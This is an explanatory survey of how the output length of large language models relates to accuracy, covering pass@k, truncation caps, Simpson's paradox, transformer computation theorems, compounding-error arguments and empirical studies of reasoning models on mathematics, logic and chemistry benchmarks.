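# Output length and accuracy in large language models

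## What is being measured when length is compared with accuracy

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A model's output length is the number of tokens it generates for one task. Many current models generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of hundreds of thousands for challenging prompts. Customers pay for these tokens and wait for them, and many people assume that longer output is better.

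Whether longer outputs are more accurate depends a good deal on what is counted and what is compared. Researchers have found them more accurate in some comparisons and less accurate in others, and both findings can hold for the same model.

### Tokens and reasoning

OpenAI's developer help page *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token of English text with about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. Other languages have other ratios. Models also split the same text differently, so token counts from two developers are only roughly comparable. Feng and colleagues counted characters instead when they studied ten models.

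A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write 408 immediately, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. Writing the steps takes more tokens, but the model can use the intermediate results when it generates the next step.

A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the name literally, since it means only that the model writes out intermediate steps as it works through a task. OpenAI's o1 made such models popular in 2024. Some months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described how to train a reasoning model. The model attempts mathematics and coding problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training rewards the correct ones.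 Some developers also provide an effort setting that changes how long the model tends to reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, from July 2026, have five or six such settings each.

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of increasing it. In sequential scaling, later computation builds on earlier computation, as in one long chain of thought. In parallel scaling, the model makes several independent attempts, and an answer is chosen by a rule such as majority vote. Ten attempts of 1,000 tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 10,000, but each attempt is still only 1,000 tokens long. A finding that more tokens help may therefore be irrelevant to whether longer answers are better.

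### Five lengths

Input length is the number of tokens in the question, instructions and any accompanying documents that a model reads before it generates anything. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models failed more often on mathematics problems with longer statements, although every problem fitted comfortably within the models' input limits. This result concerns input length, and it does not establish whether the length itself caused the extra failures or the longer statements described harder problems.

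The reasoning and the visible answer in a model's output have separate lengths. OpenAI does not show its models' reasoning tokens as answer text, but it counts and bills them as output, so a very long output can end in a one-line answer. Ranking two responses by the length of their visible answers may therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by total output length.

In coding tasks, the length of the program, in lines or tokens, is separate from the length of the reasoning, and a short program may follow long reasoning.

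Agents work through a task in many steps, using tools. The software around the model, or scaffold, runs the model's commands and returns the results. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, define an agent's trajectory as the sequence of its actions and the environment's responses. In one of their cases, a successful agent took 37 steps to fix a bug that needed a one-line change. Much of a trajectory is text that the model reads, such as source files and error messages, so its length includes input as well as output.

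### Accuracy, pass@1 and pass@k

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. Marking an answer requires first finding it in the model's output, and the rule used to find it can change the measured accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three rules for extracting the final number to the same set of outputs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule.

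For programs the usual check is to run them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 programming problems, each with several unit tests, and counted a program as correct only if it passed. They reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, which for questions with one right answer is just accuracy. To estimate pass@k, they generated n programs for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

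pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all wrong. If 3 of 10 programs are right, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

The best model tested by Chen and colleagues solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was right for 77.5%, but finding the right one depended on the tests themselves. When they instead picked the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%. Both improvements came from generating more programs and did not require longer ones.

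Small tests also make accuracy noisy. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition used throughout this literature, has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the most instability on the smallest tests. An apparent effect of length can easily be the same size as this random variation.

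### Four questions

"Does longer mean better?" can stand for any of these:

- Do models that write more score higher?
- Does one model do worse on the questions where it writes more?
- Of several answers by one model to the same question, is the longer one more often right?
- Does accuracy rise if someone makes the model write more?

Each comparison leaves in a different confounder, meaning a third factor that affects both length and accuracy and so distorts the link between them.

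Comparisons of length and accuracy between models are confounded by everything else that differs between them, including size, training data and training method. Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which solved 26.7% of the AIME problems. After they trained it on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, it solved 50.0%. The training taught the model to reason at length but also exposed it to worked attempts at hard problems, and nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the gain came from each.

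Differences in difficulty confound comparisons of one model's answers across questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers on six mathematics benchmarks were more often wrong, most clearly beyond 10,000 tokens. On the logic problems in *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), accuracy fell from 94.66% for the shortest outputs to below 40% for the longest. Output length also correlated with a measure of the problems' logical complexity, at 0.65 where the correct verdict was "true" and 0.62 where it was "false". If a model writes more on harder problems and also gets more of them wrong, long outputs will be associated with more errors whether the extra reasoning hurts, helps or does nothing.

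Difficulty can reverse the sign of the correlation between length and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, once each. On the easy questions, 90% of its 80 short answers and 95% of its 20 long answers are right. On the hard questions, 30% of its 20 short answers and 40% of its 80 long answers are right.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
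| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 51 of 100 right (51%) |

Long answers are right more often than short ones on both easy and hard questions, yet their pooled accuracy is 27 points lower. This is because each pooled rate is an average weighted by the mix of easy and hard questions. Easy questions make up 80% of those that got short answers, so the pooled rate for short answers is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. They make up only 20% of those that got long answers, so the pooled rate for long answers is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%. If the model had given as many short answers as long ones in each difficulty group, at the same success rates, the short answers would have been right 60% of the time and the long ones 67.5%.

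Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. According to the entry, the reversal cannot occur if the grouping factor (here difficulty) is unrelated to the factor under study (here length). In language models the two are usually related, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found such a reversal in the records of real coding agents.

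Longer outputs can still be more accurate when they come from harder problems. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o logic problems containing an operator with a made-up name, TARN, which the prompt defined. On problems with two operations in a row, the model replied in 5 tokens on average and got 36% right. On problems with three, it wrote out its reasoning, using 321 tokens on average, and got 98% right.

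Splitting questions into easy and hard removes only part of the confounding by difficulty, since some hard questions are harder than others. Comparing several answers to the same question removes the rest. Feng and colleagues generated 16 chains of thought for every question. They subtracted the question's average length from the length of each chain, did the same with correctness, and correlated the results. They dropped questions that the model always or never got right, because correctness doesn't vary between attempts at those questions. For most of the models, the shorter attempts were more often right. *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2026 study, also found an effect of length on questions that a model sometimes solves. Accuracy on these questions peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers and fell for shorter and longer answers. Length made little difference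 on the easiest and hardest questions.

Such a comparison does not control for how the attempt unfolds. A model that takes a wrong approach early on may spend thousands of tokens pursuing it and backtracking, and may also be more likely to finish with a wrong answer. The wrong approach would then explain both the length and the error. Feng and colleagues found some support for this reading, since the share of a chain's steps in abandoned branches predicted errors more consistently than length did.

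To find out what length itself does, researchers have to change it. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model reason for longer by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning and adding the word "Wait". They could also shorten the reasoning by inserting the marker early. Other experimenters ask for longer reasoning in the prompt or turn up an effort setting. Because the model and the questions stay the same, neither difficulty nor differences in training can explain a change in accuracy. The intervention may still alter more than length, so the tokens it produces may differ from those the model would have produced without it. "Wait" adds tokens, but it also prompts the model to recheck what it has just written, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that blocking the end too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

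### Truncation

The cap that evaluators set on the number of tokens a model may generate can affect all four comparisons, because generation stops when an output reaches it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), another book by Verma, describes how this happens with reasoning models. The cap is often copied from tests of models that do not reason at length, and a reasoning model can reach it before producing an answer line. The scoring program then has nothing to mark and gives the attempt a zero, although the model had not yet given any answer, right or wrong.

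Verma measured the size of the effect by running Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changing only the cap.

| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Outputs that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of this rise in accuracy comes from answers having room to finish, rather than from more thinking. Once 97% of answers finished, doubling the cap again added 1.14 points. With the same model's reasoning mode switched on and a cap of 256 tokens, outputs averaged 256 reasoning tokens and no answer tokens, and accuracy was 8.4%. Verma therefore advises evaluators to count reasoning and answer tokens separately and to report how many outputs hit the cap.

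Truncation lowers the measured accuracy of long outputs most, because the longest outputs are the ones that hit the cap. If a model would get 80% of its answers right at any length, but a cap cuts off the longest tenth of its outputs before they reach an answer, that tenth scores zero and the rest score 80%. Accuracy then appears to drop sharply for the longest outputs, even though length made no difference to whether the model would have answered correctly.

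In real tests, length limits can lower measured accuracy by cutting responses off. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that 65% of responses on a broad multiple-choice test and 57% on a medical one reached their length limits, and a second model acting as judge typically gave the truncated responses low marks. Rao and colleagues found that a 256-token limit produced false drops in accuracy of 30 to 54 points on their unfamiliar operators, because the model wrote more about those and so more of its output was cut off.

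A high token limit reduces truncation but does not always eliminate it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models with a cap of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the cap cut off fewer than 1% of each model's outputs. On AIME problems, it cut off 6.8% to 11.4% of outputs from the four reasoning models and 0.3% to 6.8% from the other four. Using the same cap for every model therefore truncates more outputs from the models that write more, which also biases comparisons between models.

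Hochlehnert and colleagues checked whether truncation could explain their finding that long answers are more often wrong. Answers close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always incorrect. But the trend persisted among complete answers well short of the limit, so truncation accounts for only part of it.

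## Theory of why extra tokens help or hurt

### Why written steps add computing power

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform about 60 stages of dependent computation before it generates a token, however hard the question is. Writing out intermediate results allows more stages, because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input. A result written in the text goes back in at the first layer, and the next 60 stages can build on it.

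Suppose five cups stand in a row and n instructions rearrange them one after another. A person can find the final order in n easy steps by noting the order after each instruction. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve this problem for arbitrarily long lists of instructions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of the task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. When the models wrote out the order after each rearrangement, even those with few layers solved the task. Models that learned to predict the same intermediate orders but could not read them back as input did much worse, so the extra information in the training data does not explain the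 gain.

Li and colleagues also proved a general theorem about Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute. In the proof, the transformer writes the value of one gate per token, after looking up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. Without intermediate tokens, the same kind of transformer cannot compute whether a long string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, fixed numerical precision and internal vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length. It also allows a different set of weights for each input length.

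Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the number of tokens a transformer writes affects what it can compute. They proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. They also proved upper limits on what transformers can compute with a given number of tokens.

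| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | None beyond those solvable with about log n of memory |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

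A logarithmic number of tokens adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where it would help. A number proportional to n is enough for the cups problem, and about n² tokens are enough to decide whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the chain of thought.

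Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text length, an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens) and a small change to how a layer's input is usually normalised. The claim that n tokens add power also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the next class up.

Both sets of theorems support the claim that some problems need a minimum amount of written work, which grows with the size of the problem. The tokens must also contain the results of that work, so Li and colleagues' construction gives no reason to expect a benefit from a row of dots. The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. They also do not give a success rate for a real model on a real question. They cannot show that length hurts accuracy, because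 in Li and colleagues' definitions the set of solvable problems can only grow as the number of tokens rises.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found something like this minimum in practice. Across many prompts asking for shorter reasoning, a model tended to answer a question correctly only if its chain of thought exceeded a certain number of tokens, and this threshold varied by question.

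### Compounding errors

The best-known argument against length is that each extra step adds another chance of error. If each step of an output is right with probability p, independently of the others, and no error is repaired, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. The computer scientist Yann LeCun showed this on a slide at New York University as P(correct) = (1−e)ⁿ, where e is the chance of an error at each token, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The slide included the words "assuming independence of errors".

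If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never does. If the model catches and repairs nine in ten errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% of the time.

| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
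| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

When a model repairs errors at a constant rate, accuracy still declines exponentially with length, but more slowly, so a chain can be ten times as long for the same accuracy. This weakens the claim that long outputs must fail, because the formula alone no longer determines the length at which failure becomes likely. That length depends on how many errors the model leaves unrepaired, which has to be measured.

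The decline can also level off if the model can recover from errors later. The table assumes that the model repairs an error at once or never. Suppose instead that at each step, a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a model on the wrong track has a 10% chance of noticing and returning. The share of chains on the right track then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and stays there as the chains get longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of the original argument but asks whether its assumptions hold for trained models that work with a verifier, a program or model that checks their output. He argues that if a mathematical model with recoverable errors fits the data better, the exponential formula is the wrong description of those systems.

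Accuracy also depends on whether errors are independent, because errors that cluster in a few outputs make fewer outputs wrong than the same number spread evenly. If 1% of outputs start from a misreading of the question and are wrong at every step, while the other 99% contain no errors, the error rate per step is 1%, but 99% of outputs are correct at any length.

Correcting errors also takes tokens. If the 100-step chain above reaches its 90% accuracy through a check after each step, it becomes twice as long and much more accurate, assuming the checks introduce no errors of their own. The compounding-error argument therefore applies to extra steps that can go wrong, not to extra tokens in general.

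It also doesn't account for the size of each step. A model that does a calculation in 10 steps instead of 100 must do more in each step, and larger steps are harder to get right.

### A best length in between

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, built a model of this trade-off. A task consists of T operations, such as T additions, and the chain of thought divides them into N equal steps. At each step the language model first writes down the next sub-question and then answers it. Either can go wrong, and both must be right at every step. The accuracy of the whole chain is

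A(N) = α [(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

The first bracket is the chance of a correct sub-question. Its error rate is T/C, where T is the size of the whole task and C is the largest task the model's training covers. The second bracket is the chance of a correct sub-answer. Its error rate is the number of operations per step, T/N, divided by the model's ability, M. The constant α does not depend on N. Adding steps makes each sub-answer easier but adds chances of writing a wrong sub-question.

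To find the best N, write u for T/(NM), the error rate of a sub-answer. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of A(N) to zero gives

u/(1 − u) + ln(1 − u) = −ln(1 − T/C)

The left side rises steadily from 0 as u goes from 0 towards 1, so exactly one value, u\*, solves the equation. The best length is

N\* = T/(M u\*)

M does not appear in the equation for u\*, so the best length is inversely proportional to ability, and a model twice as able needs half as many steps. A larger T raises both the numerator of N\* and u\*, which is in the denominator. When T is small compared with C, u\* is roughly √(2T/C) and N\* is roughly √(TC/2)/M, so a task four times as large needs about twice as many steps, each about twice as large. N\* keeps rising with T over the range that Wu and colleagues consider, where T/C is at most 0.9. They write the same solution as N\* = TZ/(M(Z + 1)), where Z is the lower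 real branch of the Lambert W function, the inverse of x eˣ, evaluated at −(1 − T/C)/e.

These invented values illustrate the shape of the curve. The first results column uses T = 20, M = 40, C = 2,000 and α = 1. The next doubles T to 40, and the last keeps T at 20 and doubles M to 80.

| Steps | First case | Task twice as large | Model twice as able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 0% | 74.3% |
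| 2 | 55.1% | 24.0% | **75.0%** |
| 4 | **56.3%** | 29.2% | 74.2% |
| 6 | 55.9% | **29.7%** | 72.9% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 28.5% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 23.9% | 63.6% |

The peak moves from 4 steps to 6 for the larger task and to 2 for the more capable model. It is rather flat here, so a moderate error in choosing the length lowers accuracy only slightly.

Accuracy falls past the peak only because wrong sub-questions compound. If T/C were zero, accuracy would rise with every additional step. The formula has no term for repairing mistakes, and Wu and colleagues note that they treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a task. The reply to the compounding argument therefore applies to their model too, since a language model that repairs most of its mistakes would have a longer best length or a much slower decline in accuracy. They extend the result beyond linear error rates,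 but in the general case they prove only that a lower bound on the best length changes with difficulty and ability, not that the best length itself does.

#### The experiments

Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with 5 to 9 layers, on sums of up to 80 additions. A control token specified how many additions to perform per step, which let the researchers vary the length of the chain without changing the problem. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers, as the theory predicts.

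On sums of 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. This decline is steeper than the formula allows. If all 5 steps succeed 96% of the time, each succeeds about 99.2% of the time (again with α = 1). Smaller steps should be at least as reliable, so all 24 should succeed at least 82% of the time. A likely reason for the gap is that the models had more trouble writing sub-questions for small steps. The training loss on sub-question tokens was about three times as high for steps of one addition as for steps of twelve. In the formula, this error rate is the same for all step sizes. The solutions in the training data also left no room for correcting earlier mistakes, so the experiment built in the assumption that mistakes go uncorrected, on which the decline depends.

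The evidence from ordinary language models is less direct. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models hard competition problems and generated 60 solutions to each problem, using worked examples of three levels of complexity to vary the length. They measured length in lines of reasoning instead of tokens. The most accurate length fell from 14 lines for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. The best length for a question also correlated with its difficulty, at 0.57 for the smallest Qwen model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for four other models.

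These figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers picked the best length after seeing the results, and with 60 solutions spread over many lengths, one lucky solution at a rare length can make that length look best. The examples in the prompt changed the average length but did not fix the length of each solution, so some solutions may be long because the model had already made a mistake.

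Wu and colleagues also tested a practical method on 100 graduate-level science questions. They grouped a model's answers by length, kept the three groups whose answers agreed most, and took a majority vote among those. This beat an ordinary majority vote. But they chose the groups by agreement rather than length, so the gain may not come from avoiding long chains.

#### Other explanations of the peak

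Other theories also predict a best length that grows with difficulty and shrinks with ability. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) derives this length from a balance between underfitting and overfitting. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the best length rose steadily from school mathematics through five levels of competition problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a path down a tree of choices, where each step narrows the possible answers. It also criticises Wu and colleagues for relying on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. Because several theories predict this pattern, finding it in experiments doesn't show that compounding errors are the cause.

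*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes errors to the limited capacity of attention rather than the difficulty of the sub-tasks. If so, a chain of reasoning could fail because the model can no longer keep track of what it has written, even if each step is easy.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared how models trained to write at different lengths performed on mathematics and code. The accuracy of single answers peaked at an intermediate length, but the accuracy of each model's most common answer kept improving with length, even where single answers had stopped improving or got worse. This is hard to explain by accumulating errors alone, because the most common answer should not become more reliable if longer chains mostly gather mistakes. In these cases, longer reasoning seems to have improved the most common answer while making individual answers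 vary more.

### Reasoning traces on 23 million logic statements

If written steps help because they allow serial computation, they should help most on problems that need many steps. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested this in *Boule or Baguette?* and found the opposite in some cases. They built PITA, a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families in two ways. Trace models learned to write the proof and then the verdict, while direct models learned to give only the verdict.

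All the models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs. The statements came in four groups, which differed in depth (the number of proof steps, including backtracking) and breadth (how many distinct statements exist at a given size). Two groups were broad and shallow: all of propositional logic, and statements that use only "implies". The other two were narrow. In one, the task was in effect to check whether a proposition appears in a list. The other, by far the deepest of the four, used variants of the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two pigeons. Proofs of these variants can be exponentially long.

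The trace models usually did better on the broad groups, especially at larger sizes. The direct models did better on the narrow groups, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole statements. The same pattern appeared in all three model families.

Much of the trace models' trouble on deep problems came from proofs that never ended. When they did reach a verdict, they generally made fewer errors than the direct models. Truncation causes a similar problem in ordinary tests. A direct model always gives an answer and can be right by luck on a true-or-false question, while an endless proof gets no credit. The 50-point gap is therefore better evidence that models trained on shorter proofs could not reliably finish longer ones than that the extra steps led them to wrong conclusions, for which it is poor evidence.

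To see whether the reversal depended on this dataset, Tong and colleagues studied a much simpler task with a one-layer transformer. Symbols form separate chains, such as A → B → C, and the model must decide whether one symbol leads to another. Depth is the length of the chains and breadth is their number. The direct model's accuracy on unfamiliar distances fell with the square of the breadth, while the trace model's stayed high. Greater depth favoured the direct model, which needed internal vectors twice as wide to handle chains twice as long, while the trace model needed vectors four times as wide. According to the mathematical analysis, this is because a longer trace spreads the relevant information over more tokens, which makes it harder to pick out.

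The Kempner Institute's summary for general readers, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), attributes the harm from long traces to this dilution. The paper more cautiously treats the simple task as a parallel case and says that different mechanisms may be at work in the large models, where the conspicuous failure was proofs that never ended.

These results are consistent with the theorems on serial computation, which concern the best possible weights rather than the ones that training on short proofs produces. The experiment also compares writing a proof with writing none, so it does not identify a best length between the two. The models learned by imitating fixed formal proofs, whereas many current reasoning models develop their own chains of thought through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Tong and colleagues also point out that many demanding tasks are both broad and deep, and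 they think making models better at long reasoning is more promising for those tasks than having them answer directly.

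## Correlations between length and accuracy in a model's own answers

The easiest way to study length and accuracy is to let a model answer questions as it usually does and compare the lengths of its right and wrong answers. In reasoning models, the wrong answers are usually longer. The gap tends to shrink when the answers being compared are more closely matched, and it almost disappears when they follow the same plan.

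### Comparisons across questions

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models. The models were R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training an existing small model on R1's outputs, and DeepScaleR, which other researchers made by training R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, the larger collection of competition problems that contains MATH-500.

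| Model | Questions | Mean tokens, right answers | Mean tokens, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |

On MATH, wrong answers were more than twice as long as right ones. The output cap of about 8,000 tokens probably explains some of this difference. Wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, which suggests that many of them were cut off at the cap.

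In the same data, difficulty also lengthens answers, even when the model makes no mistakes. On MATH questions that DeepScaleR and R1-Distill-1.5B both got right all ten times, DeepScaleR wrote 1,691 tokens on average. On questions that DeepScaleR always got right but R1-Distill-1.5B did not, it wrote 2,833. All of these DeepScaleR answers were right, so errors cannot explain the extra length. The second set of questions was probably just harder.

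Answer length follows difficulty less closely among questions that a model never solves. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 7,387 tokens on MATH questions that it never solved but DeepScaleR sometimes did, and 6,500 on questions that neither model ever solved. Su and colleagues call this underthinking, and attribute it to the model either failing to detect the extra difficulty or lacking the knowledge to work on the question further.

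Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose cap was about four times as high, found a stronger link between long answers and errors in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. However, the six benchmarks they pooled differ greatly in difficulty. R1-Distill-1.5B solved 84.9% of MATH-500 but 28.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, and models also write much more on AIME, so difficulty may account for part of the link.

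#### One benchmark, four models

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, avoided mixing benchmarks. They ran four reasoning models three times on each of 150 MATH-500 problems and sorted each model's 450 answers into ten equal groups by length.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Best tenth | Second-longest tenth | Longest tenth | Mean words, longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
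| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 49 percentage points between its most accurate length group and its longest answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's fell by 31 points and then partly recovered. Each group has only 45 answers, so an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Qwen3's recovery could be due to chance, but R1's drop is too large to be explained that way.

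Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long answer from R1 or its distilled version indicates that the model is having difficulty. A long answer from QwQ or Qwen3 is weaker evidence of difficulty, because these models routinely write at length.

Some of the contrast between the models may also come from the test setup, because the cap on answer length may have truncated some models' answers and not others'. The longest answers from the two models that collapsed averaged about 4,500 to 4,700 words, or at least 6,000 tokens by the usual rule of thumb and more with mathematical notation. That is close enough to the stated cap of 8,192 tokens that it may have cut many of them off. Qwen3's longest answers averaged 8,898 words, which would not fit under the cap, so it evidently did not limit all four models in the same way.

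Difficulty also contributes. R1's correct answers averaged 299 words in prealgebra and 1,190 in intermediate algebra, so the harder subjects make up more of the longest groups. But MATH-500's difficulty levels, from 1 to 5, explain little of the accuracy gap between shorter and longer answers. The shorter half of R1's answers was 88% accurate and the longer half 71%. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the answers no longer than the median for their difficulty level, accuracy was 87.6%, which implies about 72% for the rest. The gap is nearly as large within levels as overall. But five levels are a coarse measure, and problems on the same level can still differ a good deal in difficulty.

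#### Text that makes no difference

Some of the length may have no effect on accuracy. For each right answer, Zhai and colleagues cut the reasoning off after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They recorded the earliest cut that still gave the right answer and called everything after it redundant. By this measure, between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and benchmark. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the typical answer needed only the first step.

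This measure probably overstates redundancy. It uses the earliest success, so one lucky early answer causes all later reasoning to be counted as redundant. It also reflects what the model could have worked out without writing anything. When GPT-4o-mini, a model without reasoning training, read the same partial reasoning from Qwen3 on MATH-500, measured redundancy fell from 91% to 31%. It is also hard to tell during generation when the useful part has ended. A rule that stopped R1 once two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number cut its text by 68% but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%.

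Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to training that rewards right answers regardless of length. Their mathematical model assumes that further reasoning never undoes progress, so another attempt at a step can only raise the chance of success and there is never a reason to stop. This assumption may explain why language models write so much, but it cannot explain why long answers are more often wrong.

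#### A chemistry test

Wrong answers are also longer outside mathematics. In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) tested 38 open models on 5,111 questions about the structure of molecules, such as how many rings a molecule contains. In each of the ten best models, wrong answers were longer on average than right ones. Some questions asked for one property and others for as many as five. A question with five parts takes more writing and counts as right only if every part is right, so one would expect longer answers to be wrong more often.

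Yet higher effort settings generally improved the scores. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 26.5% at medium effort and 47.5% at high effort. A model can write more on the questions it gets wrong and still score much higher at a higher effort setting. Making the model write less because its wrong answers were longer would probably have lowered its score.

### Repeated answers to the same question

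Comparing answers to the same question avoids confounding by difficulty. One way to do this is to rank each question's answers by length, so that every question contributes one answer to each rank.

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ranked five answers per question by length, using R1, three distilled versions of it and two other reasoning models, QwQ and LIMO. The questions came from MATH-500, three years of AIME, an olympiad-level mathematics set and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest, but the differences in accuracy were much smaller. Accuracy did not rise consistently with length, and on the harder mathematics it sometimes fell.

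Zeng and colleagues looked only at questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The right answers were shorter on average for every model on every test, and the gap was widest for weaker models such as R1-Distill-1.5B. The 32,000-token cap probably had little effect on this result, since raising the cap beyond 16,000 made little difference to accuracy on AIME.

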